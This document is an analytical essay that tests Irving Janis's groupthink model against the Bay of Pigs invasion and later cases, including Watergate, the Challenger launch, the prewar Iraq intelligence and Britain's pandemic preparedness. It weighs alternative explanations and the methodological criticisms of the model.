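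Eight bombers attacked Castro's airfields on 15 April, but photographs confirmed only five aircraft destroyed. The CIA's cover story, that the pilots were defectors, soon began to fail at the United Nations. On Rusk's advice, Kennedy cancelled the strikes planned for dawn on the day of the landing. About 1,400 men went ashore on 17 April. Coral reefs delayed them, and they met militia where they had expected almost nobody. That morning Castro's remaining aircraft sank the ship carrying the brigade's ammunition reserve and drove another aground. By the next day Castro had about 20,000 troops facing the beaches.

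Kennedy refused to rescue the exiles by force. According to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, he feared that American help might prompt the Soviet Union to move on Berlin. He did let Navy jets escort one last bombing raid at dawn on 19 April, but the bomber crews were on Nicaraguan time and arrived before the jets had taken off. Castro's jets shot down two of the bombers, and four Americans died. The exiles ran out of ammunition that day, and Castro's forces captured almost the whole brigade. Kirkpatrick records that rescuers picked up 26 survivors and that Castro's side reportedly suffered 1,800 casualties.

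### What Janis saw

Janis found nearly all his symptoms in this story. He traced the illusion of invulnerability to the group's belief that it could keep American responsibility secret, which he said survived even the leaks to the press. The group's stereotype of the enemy consisted of three false assumptions: that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade, and that he was not clever enough to put down an uprising. Janis conceded that faulty intelligence was largely to blame, but stressed that none of Kennedy's advisers even questioned the CIA about the assumptions.

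Janis cites the handling of moral objections as evidence that members took their own morality for granted. Schlesinger put his objections in a memorandum but kept them to himself in meetings. Kennedy invited J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to state his misgivings to the policy-makers, then went on to the next item without asking for reactions.

Janis saw pressure to conform in how Kennedy ran the meetings. Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask whether anyone else shared it. When he polled the members at the most crucial meeting, he skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

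Janis relied on Schlesinger's memoir, *A Thousand Days*, for evidence of self-censorship. Schlesinger "bitterly reproached" himself for having kept so silent, and could explain his silence only by saying that "the circumstances of the discussion" had undone his impulse to protest. He also remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Janis called that consensus an illusion, because Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held very different assumptions about the plan.

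Janis named Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, and Rusk as mindguards. Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party, told him the President had made up his mind, and said, "Don't push it any further." Rusk had heard strong objections from three officials outside the group (Chester Bowles, Edward R. Murrow and Roger Hilsman) and did not pass them on. Janis's article gives an example from this case of every symptom except collective rationalisation.

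### Secrecy and the assumptions about Castro

Janis's claim about secrecy has held up worst. In February Schlesinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, warned that any action, however well disguised, "will be ascribed to the United States", and predicted protest and sabotage on several continents. Janis wrote that the group had failed to consider this danger. On 1 April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to the American ambassador in Moscow about bands of Cuban émigrés and American money for overthrowing Castro. Notes of the meeting on 6 April record that Kennedy wanted a more plausible denial "although recognizing that we would be accused". On 11 April Barnes (1961), a senior CIA official, advised Schlesinger in *Memorandum From C. Tracy Barnes* on what to tell reporters. He thought the press "too smart and, at the moment,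 too well informed" to accept anything short of a flat denial as a no.

The members wanted to be able to deny their part, though they knew that many people would guess it. That may still have been foolish. National Security Archive (2026) quotes Kirkpatrick's verdict that "Plausible denial was a pathetic illusion". But he was criticizing the CIA for letting a covert operation grow too large to hide, and officials can make that mistake without sharing a feeling of invulnerability.

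Janis was also wrong to say that nobody questioned the assumptions about Castro's forces. General Thomas White, the head of the Air Force, told the other Chiefs on 10 January that he saw little hope of a successful uprising. The Chiefs' February evaluation counted a militia of 200,000 to 300,000 and warned that the air strikes could fail if the Cubans had jets. The CIA believed they had none, but they did. Officials from several departments discussed the chances of an uprising on 7 February and, according to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, could not agree on what to recommend. Later that month an Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel B. W. Tarwater, inspected the exiles' air base and put the odds against achieving surprise from the air at about 85 to 15. He added that one surviving Cuban plane could sink part or all of the invasion fleet. The Chiefs told McNamara that they found his assessment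 generally valid.

These doubts got weaker as they passed from one office to the next. Odds of thirty to seventy became "fair", and McNamara read that word in a report that also called the first phase favourable. Wheeler and Gray may have softened their wording because they did not want to spoil a project their superiors liked, which would be a little like groupthink. They may also have been following the usual style of staff officers.

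### A group twelve weeks old

Cohesion is the most essential condition in Janis's theory, and the group that considered the invasion had little of it. Kennedy had been President for twelve weeks when the exiles landed. Attendance at the meetings kept changing. None of the Chiefs came on 11 March, Burke came on 16 March, and Gray described the 5 April meeting as "very small". The plan's main advocates in the CIA had worked on it under Eisenhower, while most of the civilians judging it had just arrived.

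The soldiers and the civilians did not get on. Poole's history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes the Chiefs as considerably older men who had little in common with Kennedy. In late January the White House cancelled a speech by Burke because it supposedly strayed outside military matters. In an interview in the 1970s, Lemnitzer still called the new civilians arrogant. Kennedy said in the summer of 1961 that he had been too new to the presidency at the time of the critical meetings to have built a good working relationship with the Chiefs.

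People can become attached to a group quickly, and some of the newcomers were very proud of theirs. In a memorandum on 10 April, Schlesinger told Kennedy that his administration had "changed the face of American foreign policy" in the eighty days since 20 January. (The memorandum is in the same State Department volume as Lemnitzer's orders.) Researchers count pride as a form of cohesion. But this is one man writing to his employer, and nothing suggests that the generals or the CIA's planners felt the same.

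Janis's condition of stress, in which members see little hope of a better option, fits the case better. In February the CIA told Kennedy that within about six months it would take a sizeable organised military force to remove Castro. The spring rains were coming, and Cuban pilots were training in Czechoslovakia. On 5 April Schlesinger asked why the United States should not wait for Castro to become more unpopular, but he admitted he could not tell whether delay would help the United States or Castro.

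### Who believed in the plan?

If Janis is right that groupthink is mainly internalisation, Kennedy's advisers should have come to believe in the landing. Some did approve of it. Gray's notes of the meeting on 4 April list McNamara, Mann and Adolf Berle, an adviser on Latin America, as broadly in favour. But McNamara had misunderstood what the Chiefs thought.

Others went along despite their doubts. Lemnitzer dropped his objection to the site because he believed the President had settled the matter. Burke told the inquiry Kennedy set up after the defeat that he regretted failing to "insist upon things that I felt uneasy about". General David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, recalled "a lot of sleepless hours" because there was no plan for helping the men if they got into trouble. Officers have a motive to remember doubts after a disaster, but a document from March, before the invasion, records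 the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad. The record therefore supports McCauley in classifying this case as compliance.

Burke later gave a reason for the Chiefs' silence that has little to do with friendship: they were used to Eisenhower, whose decisions ended discussion. Kennedy ran his meetings more like a college seminar and would reopen a decision up to the last moment, but the Chiefs thought matters were closed when they could still have argued. They were also reluctant to speak outside their professional field because they believed some of the new officials wanted to reduce the military's influence on foreign policy.

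Schlesinger's position was less simple than Janis made it. He began his memorandum of 5 April by apologising for not having given "a properly ordered answer" when Kennedy asked him privately for his opinion after the previous day's meeting. He opposed the landing, judging that its risks "slightly outweigh the risks of abandonment", and favoured sending exiles in quietly instead. By 10 April he was advising Kennedy on how to defend the operation, and recommended that subordinates tell any necessary lies. He also saw merit in Rusk's idea that someone other than the President should make the final decision, so that this person could take the blame if the operation failed. He had become something like the domesticated dissenters whom Thomson described in Johnson's administration.

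Rusk is an odd example of a mindguard. On 31 March Bowles (1961), in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State*, told Rusk that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing". Bowles objected that it seemed to break international law, was inherently risky and would turn world opinion against the United States. Four days later Rusk opposed the plan in front of Kennedy, and Schlesinger had already made the point about world opinion in writing. If Rusk had passed the memorandum on, Kennedy would have learned little new, though hearing another senior official object might have mattered. Robert Kennedy's warning is better evidence of mindguarding, because he told a known doubter to stop.

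### What the CIA told the White House

If Kennedy's advisers reasoned sensibly from false information, groupthink isn't needed to explain the result. The National Security Archive summarises Kirkpatrick's case that this is largely what happened. He found that the CIA had no intelligence showing that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders, and that its officials misled the White House into thinking success was still likely. He wrote that at some point the officials should have told the President to halt the operation.

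The CIA's figures for the Cuban resistance grew as the landing approached. On 11 March it reported about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. In a paper of 16 March it counted 2,500 to 3,000 active resisters and estimated that a quarter of the population would actively support a well-armed force that had gained a foothold. In mid-March the CIA's base in Miami had six paramilitary agents in Cuba. In its final plan of 12 April, the agency reported nearly 7,000 insurgents under some degree of control through its agents. The three counts measure slightly different things, so they do not prove that anyone inflated them, but an adviser who remembered only the totals would have thought the resistance had tripled in a month.

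The mistaken belief that the invaders could retreat to the mountains probably did more harm. According to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, Bundy told Kennedy on 8 February that Defense and the CIA thought the invaders would at worst get into the mountains. This made failure seem tolerable. But moving the landing to Zapata put the exiles far from the Escambray mountains, and most of them had no guerrilla training anyway. On 19 April, with the battle nearly lost, Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy it was time for the brigade to "go guerrilla". Richard Bissell, who directed the operation for the CIA, replied that the men were not prepared to do that. Lemnitzer was surprised, because he had not known this basic fact about the plan. Still, he could have seen the distance to the mountains on a map, and the Chiefs had themselves noted in March that the enemy could seal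 the exits from the beachhead.

Other insiders disputed Kirkpatrick's account. Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal, and Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, blamed the cancelled air strikes and the administration's political restrictions. The CIA's official history likewise calls deniability the "albatross" around the planners' necks. Kirkpatrick deliberately passed no judgement on decisions by officials outside the agency, so his survey cannot settle how much the White House was to blame. It is more useful for judging whether there was groupthink inside the CIA. Dulles took military advice from officers deeply involved in the project, and the agency's senior review committee never examined the plan, which sounds like insulation. But Kirkpatrick also describes divided command, personal friction and an air unit that insisted on its independence, so the group was hardly close-knit.

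### Kramer's political explanation

Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations at Stanford, reassessed the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions in 1998, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis first wrote. He concluded that members' efforts to preserve cohesion had mattered less in both decisions than Janis argued, and that how each President saw his options had mattered more. Kennedy and Johnson judged the alternatives mainly by their political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid unacceptable political losses and damage to their reputations. Kramer accepted that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but he attributed the flaws to political psychology rather than the social psychology of small groups.

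The Cuban documents give this explanation a good deal of support. According to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, Bissell warned in February that if Kennedy disbanded the brigade, its members would be "angry, disillusioned and aggressive" and would talk to the press. Schlesinger thought that calling off the landing might look like a failure of nerve and would raise Castro's prestige. Kennedy could therefore foresee harm from cancelling, while going ahead offered at least some chance of success. Politics also explains why he moved the landing and cancelled the dawn air strikes, whereas a wish to agree does not. Both changes made the operation smaller or quieter, which fits poorly with the suggestion in Raven's *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) that members tried to outdo one another in extreme action against an enemy.

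Kramer's argument implies that Johnson might have escalated the Vietnam War even with a less friendly circle of advisers, because he feared the political damage of losing. That would make the domestication of dissenters less important, since he would have had his own reasons to discount what they said.

Kramer's political account explains why Kennedy wanted a quiet landing, but not why he thought one could work. Even a President who cared only about his reputation would have had every reason to find out the true odds, because a public defeat would damage it most. The account also barely explains why men with serious doubts told him so little in the meetings.

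### The best case for Janis

The newer documents support Janis's account here, because they record far more doubt than anyone voiced in the meetings. Schlesinger, Lemnitzer and Burke all held back some of their reservations. In June 1961 General Maxwell Taylor's inquiry, which Kennedy had ordered, concluded that the Chiefs had not opposed the plan and "by their acquiescing in it gave others the impression of approval". Ten years later, Janis published a similar account of how silence creates an illusion of unanimity.

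The notes of 4 April also support Janis's claim that the CIA controlled the discussion. Kennedy said again that he preferred to infiltrate the exiles in units of 200 to 250 and build up from there. Hawkins answered that small landings would only alert Castro, who would eliminate the groups one by one. He may have been right, but he was also defending his own plan, and Gray's notes do not record anyone asking for a second opinion. Kennedy seems to have thought the meetings were partly at fault, since he changed his procedures before the missile crisis of 1962.

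Beckner (2012), in *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, offers weaker support. She looked for signs of groupthink in Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam, and found that cases with more signs tended to have worse decision processes. But she counted faults such as a poor search for information and an incomplete survey of the alternatives as signs of groupthink, so her method partly guaranteed the result.

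A defender of the model can therefore still argue that the group showed self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity, but will have more trouble arguing that attachment to the group caused them. Burke and Lemnitzer held back because of deference and poor relations with the civilians, whereas Janis's theory predicts silence from people who are too attached to their group to disturb it. Schlesinger, the witness Janis relied on most, may have felt some of that attachment.

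The table covers all twenty-two elements of the model.

| Element | Evidence for it | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Antecedent conditions** | | |
| Cohesion | Schlesinger's pride in the new administration | Most members were new to one another, and soldiers and civilians distrusted each other |
| Insulation | Few officials knew of the plan | Covert operations require secrecy |
| Lack of impartial leadership | Kennedy let the CIA dominate discussion | Kennedy had doubts himself and asked for disagreements to come to him |
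| Lack of methodical procedure | The Chiefs approved evaluations after a twenty-minute briefing | A new President had not yet settled how to work |
| Similar members | Nearly everyone wanted Castro gone | That was ordinary Cold War policy |
| External stress, low hope | The CIA said time was running out | Soviet arms really were strengthening Castro |
| Low self-esteem | Little; the new administration was confident | None needed |
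| **Symptoms** | | |
| Invulnerability | Members hoped to hide the American role | They expected accusations and wanted to be able to deny them |
| Collective rationalisation | Janis's article gives no example | None needed |
| Belief in the group's morality | Nobody discussed Fulbright's objections after he spoke | Members put political costs first |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Planners underrated Castro's forces | The CIA supplied poor intelligence |
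| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy passed over Schlesinger in the poll | He asked for Schlesinger's view in private after the meeting of 4 April |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger, Lemnitzer and Burke held back doubts | They deferred to the President or kept to their professional roles |
| Illusion of unanimity | The Chiefs' silence passed for approval | McNamara misread an unclear report |
| Mindguards | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop | The President had already read Schlesinger's objections |
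| **Decision defects** | | |
| Few alternatives | The main options all used the brigade | Disbanding it carried a political cost |
| Unclear objectives | The landing had to be both quiet and strong enough to win | Political and military aims really did conflict |
| Preferred option not re-examined | Zapata went ahead despite the Chiefs' reservations | The Chiefs did not press them |
| Rejected options not re-examined | Nobody revived the Trinidad plan | Kennedy had ruled it out as too visible |
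| Poor search for information | The Chiefs could not put their staffs to work on the plan as usual | The CIA controlled access |
| Selective attention to facts | McNamara missed the poor odds | The Chiefs left the figures out |
| No contingency plans | The exiles had no workable retreat | The CIA let others believe they had one |

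## Do other historical cases support the model?

Janis's 1972 book examined three American failures besides the Bay of Pigs. In 1941 Admiral Kimmel and his staff in Hawaii concentrated on training instead of defence, despite warnings that Japan might attack. In 1950 President Harry Truman and his advisers sent troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea, and China entered the war. From 1964 to 1967 President Johnson's circle escalated the war in Vietnam. Janis compared these failures with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan to revive the economies of post-war Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. According to Esser, Janis used the contrast to work out the symptoms of groupthink and some of its causes and effects.

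In 1982 Janis added the Watergate cover-up, in which President Richard Nixon and his aides tried to hide the White House's part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. It was the first case he used to test the theory, and he considered it his best example. But the test wasn't independent, because he had drawn two of his antecedent conditions for groupthink from Watergate, so the case was bound to fit them.

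### Choosing cases by how they ended

Janis began with the fiascos and then searched the records for signs of trouble in the group. A researcher who works in this order can mistake a common habit for a cause of failure. Suppose a cabinet made ten decisions that ended in disaster and ninety that turned out well, and that ministers kept serious doubts to themselves in eight of the disasters and seventy-two of the successes. Silence then accompanied 80 per cent of both, so it does not explain the disasters. A historian who studied only the ten disasters could not discover this.

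Aldag and Fuller slightly overstated the problem when they concluded that a theory built on fiascos offers no insight even into what causes fiascos. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, examined two American intelligence failures and admitted that his choice of cases had the same flaw. But he argued that a failure can still show how people went astray, and that it often allows comparisons within the case. For instance, a researcher might compare advisers who heard a warning with advisers who did not. Janis could also compare the failures with his two successes, but two is very few, and he knew how both had ended when he picked them.

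Knowing the outcome also affects how people read the evidence. Aldag and Fuller cite a 1986 study by Guzzo and colleagues as evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the group behind it worked badly. A remark at a meeting such as "we've come through worse than this" sounds like good morale if the group goes on to win and like an illusion of invulnerability if it loses. Jervis thinks accounts of intelligence failures often infer bad reasoning from a wrong answer. Researchers could hide the outcome from whoever judges the process, but it would be hard to find a judge who doesn't know what happened at Pearl Harbor, and the people who wrote the memoirs also knew the outcome.

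### Going back over Janis's cases

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock attempted a quantitative test of Janis's model. He analysed public statements by the main decision-makers in five of Janis's cases, three failures (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and the two successes. If Janis was right, the leaders in the failures should have had a simpler view of the issues, a higher opinion of their own side and a lower opinion of their opponents. Tetlock found that they did describe policy issues more simplistically and make more positive references to the United States and its allies, but they did not make significantly more negative references to the Communist states.

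Tetlock wrote that his findings "converge impressively" with Janis's, and suggested that public statements might not reveal how officials saw their opponents. The same doubt applies to the two predictions that succeeded. Officials speak in public to win support, and a government defending a war has reason to simplify the issues and praise its allies, whatever its members think in private. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy's advisers were also trying to keep the operation secret, so their public statements are a poor guide to how they discussed it.

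When Clark McCauley sorted Janis's cases into compliance and internalisation in 1989, he also checked which antecedents each one had, using his own list of eight instead of Janis's seven. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. They then considered carefully what form it should take and chose a naval blockade, the decision Janis admired. That gave McCauley eight decisions, six of them with groupthink.

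The table gives his counts as Esser reports them. Cohesion and external threat were present in all eight decisions, so the last column leaves them out.

| Decision | McCauley's classification | Antecedents present (of 8) | Present among the 6 that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Groupthink | 8 | 6 |
| Vietnam escalation | Groupthink, with compliance | 6 | 4 |
| Missile crisis: respond with force | Groupthink | 6 | 4 |
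| Bay of Pigs | Groupthink, with compliance | 5 | 3 |
| Invasion of North Korea | Groupthink | 5 | 3 |
| Pearl Harbor | Groupthink | 3 | 1 |
| Missile crisis: choose a blockade | Not groupthink | 5 | 3 |
| Marshall Plan | Not groupthink | 4 | 2 |

The groupthink decisions had 21 of a possible 36 antecedents in the last column (58 per cent), and the other two decisions had 5 of 12 (42 per cent). Aldag and Fuller point out that without Watergate, the groupthink decisions had exactly half. The careful decision to blockade Cuba scored as high as the Bay of Pigs and higher than Pearl Harbor. It would have been hard to predict from the number of antecedents which groups would decide badly.

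Some individual antecedents predicted groupthink better than the total did. McCauley found that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted his own preference, and similarity among members. He also suggested that members who are not alike may be more likely to comply without agreeing.

The first of the two missile-crisis decisions is also interesting because the crisis ended without a war. If McCauley classified it correctly, groupthink occurred and no fiasco followed. Janis's model allows for this, since groupthink only lowers the chance of success. But a researcher who studied only fiascos would have missed the case.

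McCauley's results do less damage to Janis's view of cohesion than they may seem to. If cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient, every groupthink decision should come from a cohesive group, and some good decisions should too, which is the pattern McCauley found. To test whether cohesion is necessary, he would have needed groups without it, and by his count there were none. (He counted Kennedy's advisers before the Bay of Pigs as cohesive, which is doubtful for a group twelve weeks old.)

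Tetlock returned to Janis's cases in 1992 with four colleagues. They reanalyzed seven of them and added three that Janis had named as likely examples of groupthink but had not studied closely. These were the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany under Neville Chamberlain, President Gerald Ford's rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized, and President Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. The researchers used a Q-sort, in which a judge arranges statements about a group from least to most characteristic of it. For each book or article on a case, they sorted the statements to match its author's view of the group. They then compared the result with the patterns that ideal examples of groupthink, vigilant decision-making, and other kinds of bad group decision-making would show.

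The sorting matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases, and Watergate was the clearest example of groupthink. Chamberlain's cabinet also fitted the groupthink pattern. The groups that planned the two rescues showed many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink. The Iran mission still failed, and eight American servicemen died. In 1984 another researcher, Smith, had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the decision to attempt it. Esser prefers the result of the later sorting because Smith's analysis was more casual. Someone who already knows that the mission failed can probably find a symptom to match every mistake.

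Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain of causes. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms to the decision defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, and the researchers proposed a simpler model without them.

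Ten decisions are few for estimating a model with so many parts, however many books describe each one. The agreement with Janis is not fully independent, because the historians knew how the cases had ended, and those who wrote after 1972 may have read him. The weak result for cohesion may come from the choice of cases. If almost every group in the sample was close-knit, the groups differed too little to show the effect of cohesion.

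In 1992 Neck and Moorhead analysed the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The case helps in assessing the structural conditions because the researchers did not start from a failure. According to Esser, they found five of Janis's seven antecedents, but no leader pushed a preferred verdict and the jury worked methodically. They found no symptoms of groupthink and no decision defects, and they gave most of the credit to the jury's methodical procedure. This is only one jury, but the result agrees with Tetlock's emphasis on structure and procedure.

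### Do bad procedures bring bad results?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) separately tested the last link in Janis's model, from decision defects to poor outcomes. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, they looked for the seven defects in how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out for vital American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both measures.

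Asking other people to rate the outcomes improved on Janis's earlier method, but hindsight remained a problem because anyone scoring the defects was reading about well-known events. *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) examined the missile crisis, the most thoroughly documented of the 19, and argued that new evidence showed the sources behind its score to be incomplete. The scores for the less well-documented crises are presumably no more reliable.

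Poor searches for information and bad outcomes may also go together because some crises are harder than others. A president with two days to act and no good options may search poorly and get a bad outcome, even if a better search would have made no difference.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes, and they coded how each group had worked themselves. Situational factors such as stress and time pressure made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the groups handled information. The outcomes were related to both the group's structure and its handling of information. This makes it less likely that hard circumstances alone explain bad outcomes, provided that the coding captured how hard the circumstances were.

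Their earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink*, used the 19 Cold War crises and found that faulty decision-making was not associated with similarity among members or with a recent failure. McCauley had named similarity as one of his three best predictors, but he studied only eight decisions. Biased leadership has more support, since both studies identified it as a predictor and Tetlock's structural faults include it.

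It is less clear how much of this supports groupthink in particular. Advisers may survey their options badly because they want to agree, because their leader is impatient, or because they have no staff to help them. Herek and colleagues would have found the same connection between defects and outcomes whatever the reason. The 1996 study comes closer to testing what Janis proposed, since it found that pressures toward uniformity accompanied faulty decisions, though groups can also become uniform out of fear rather than friendship.

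### Who belonged to Nixon's circle?

Watergate fits the model best in both McCauley's count and Tetlock's sorting, but how attached the members were to one another is much disputed. In a 1974 analysis, the psychologist Bertram Raven studied Nixon's circle using sociometry, which charts who in a group likes whom. He counted twelve people in the circle and did not find the mutual liking or team spirit that Janis meant by cohesion. Raven thought loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong held them together.

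Janis replied in 1982 that Raven had included too many people in the group. In Janis's view, five men had made the main decisions about the cover-up: Nixon, his chief of staff H. R. Haldeman, and the aides John Ehrlichman, John Dean and Charles Colson. Raven had also recorded bad feeling between Dean and both Haldeman and Ehrlichman, but Janis said they had been on good terms while making the crucial decisions.

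Both men may have been right about the people they counted. But a researcher who decides who belongs to a group after learning who was friends with whom can make nearly any group look cohesive, by leaving out whoever didn't get on with the rest. Janis had a reasonable argument for his five, since they were the ones deciding. Still, the dispute would be easier to settle if he had given a rule for membership before anyone looked at who liked whom.

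In the Iran–Contra affair, officials under President Ronald Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to help rebels in Nicaragua. The political scientist Paul 't Hart argued in 1990 that the group did not need team spirit, because its members had strong ties to Reagan and did what they thought he would want. He called this "anticipatory compliance". The kind of attachment matters because members tied to a leader in this way could dislike one another and still make the same decision.

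In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, Raven later explained Watergate by the same one-upmanship he saw in the Bay of Pigs, calling it a "runaway norm". For example, one aide might suggest following an opponent to see whom he meets. Another, not wanting to seem timid, might suggest tapping his telephone, and a third might suggest breaking into his office. Each suggestion makes the one before it look moderate, and the group may end up with a plan that nobody would have proposed at the start.

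In Raven's account, members keep moving further from caution. This differs slightly from Janis's concurrence-seeking, in which members settle on an option. Members care what the others think of them in both accounts, but Raven's also applies when they are rivals.

Raven also disliked the suggestion that groupthink will make a group fail. He thought the Nixon group came close to succeeding, and he called that possibility frightening. If the cover-up had worked, Watergate would not have become a fiasco, and Janis would have had no records to study. The catalogue of groupthink cases may be missing other groups that acted in much the same way and got away with it.

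### Counting statements about the Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued against launching in cold weather because they feared the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly. Their managers overruled them, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

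In 1989, Esser and Lindoerfer tried to quantify the evidence for groupthink in the Challenger accident. In the presidential commission's report on the accident, they found 88 statements that related to one of Janis's antecedents, symptoms or decision defects. They coded each as evidence that the element was present or absent. Statements pointing to groupthink outnumbered the others by two to one. During the 24 hours before launch, the ratio rose and then stayed high. They concluded that groupthink had played a part in the decision to launch.

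Aldag and Fuller objected that none of the statements gave any information about cohesion, the condition Janis thought essential, so Esser and Lindoerfer had only speculated that the group was close-knit. There were also no statements about several of the symptoms and consequences. Aldag and Fuller criticised the terms "positive" and "negative" instances of groupthink, which they took to imply that any statement counted in favour of the theory unless it directly contradicted it. They explained the rising ratio more simply, by noting that people who have to decide by a deadline naturally converge on a solution as it approaches, whether they are deciding well or badly.

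The choice of source also makes the ratio hard to interpret. The commission's job was to find out what had gone wrong, so its report was likely to contain more about faults than about good practice. Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that the decision defects might fit "any theory of poor decision making" and that they had no comparison group. The obvious comparison would be the 24 earlier shuttle flights. If coding those decisions in a similar way also produced two statements in favour for every one against, the *Challenger* figure would not support the model. But no commission had reason to investigate a launch that went well, so there are no comparable reports to code.

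The engineers' objections count against at least part of the theory. The engineers did not censor themselves, and their managers could not have thought that everyone agreed. Pressure on dissenters fits the events of that evening much better.

### Iraq and the official use of the label

By the 2000s investigators were using Janis's word in official findings. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, partly because of intelligence that Saddam Hussein had programmes to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but they found no active programmes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined how the American agencies had gone wrong. According to *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, said the agencies had suffered from "a collective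 'groupthink'".

The committee's third conclusion, which OnTheIssues (2004) reprints, was that the agencies had a "collective presumption" that Iraq's weapons programmes were active and growing. This groupthink led analysts, managers and intelligence collectors to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or play down contrary evidence. The agencies had formal procedures for challenging such assumptions but did not use them.

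The committee did more to guard against hindsight bias than most academic studies of groupthink have. Its staff, many of them former analysts, tried to disregard what had been learned since the war until they had finished reviewing the earlier material. The committee also conceded in its report that an analyst can do "meticulous and skillful analysis and be completely wrong". Still, the staff could not forget that the weapons had not been found.

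The committee described a shared assumption, and people can share an assumption without belonging to a cohesive group. Janis wrote about a handful of people who met face to face and valued one another's company. The American intelligence community consists of many agencies, and the committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people from the CIA, the Air Force, the FBI, several government departments and elsewhere. Many of the analysts are unlikely to have known one another. But they had read much of the same reporting, and they knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors in the 1990s. This shared information could have led them to the same assumption without any wish to agree. The unused procedures are the part of the finding that most resembles Janis's account.

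Jervis, who worked on the case for the US government, thinks the analysts' reasoning was better than people generally believe. He accepts that they made significant errors, but he found that their inferences were not unreasonable and at several points fit the information better than the conclusions that turned out to be correct. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their basic answer. If he is right, groupthink may help to explain the agencies' excessive confidence, but it isn't needed to explain why they were wrong.

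Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift from the agencies' earlier assessments to their October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. An analyst who hardens a judgement to suit the White House is complying with someone outside the group, which is different from wanting harmony inside it. Jervis rejects pressure from the Bush administration as an explanation for the error.

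Researchers can also look for groupthink in the wrong group. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the decision to invade Iraq cannot be blamed on intelligence failures. It cites claims that neither President George W. Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole October estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. If that is right, the analysts' state of mind had little to do with the decision, and the group to study is the President and his advisers. The Senate committee postponed to a second phase the question of whether the intelligence supported officials' public statements.

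In Britain, Lord Butler led a review of the intelligence in the same year. Davis and Persbo (2004), in *After the Butler Report*, note that the review too attributed the failings to "group think" and not to individuals. They agreed, finding that "many of the symptoms" appeared to be prevalent in the intelligence agencies and in the prime minister's office. Janis would have required practically all of the symptoms before diagnosing groupthink. The diagnosis was also comfortable for the people involved, because no individual has to answer for a mistake blamed on the whole group.

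### Groupthink and the British response to Covid

Aldag reports that Dominic Cummings, former chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, used the word "groupthink" fifteen times when he gave evidence to Parliament about the government's response to Covid. Cummings was not a neutral witness, because he had worked at the centre of that government and had since fallen out with Johnson.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reached a similar conclusion about the years before the pandemic. In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry found that groupthink had often undermined the advice ministers received on preparing for emergencies. It said advisers had too little freedom to express differing views, and too few outsiders challenged their advice. It also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its main plan assumed influenza.

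Insulation from outside challenge is one of Janis's antecedents, and advisers who do not feel free to differ may well censor themselves, so the inquiry's finding is closer to his model than loose uses of the word "groupthink" are. But the finding concerns advisory bodies that worked over many years, not the single close-knit group under stress that Janis described. People with no particular wish to agree with one another can also go wrong by relying on an influenza plan, perhaps because they inherited it and saw no reason to start again.

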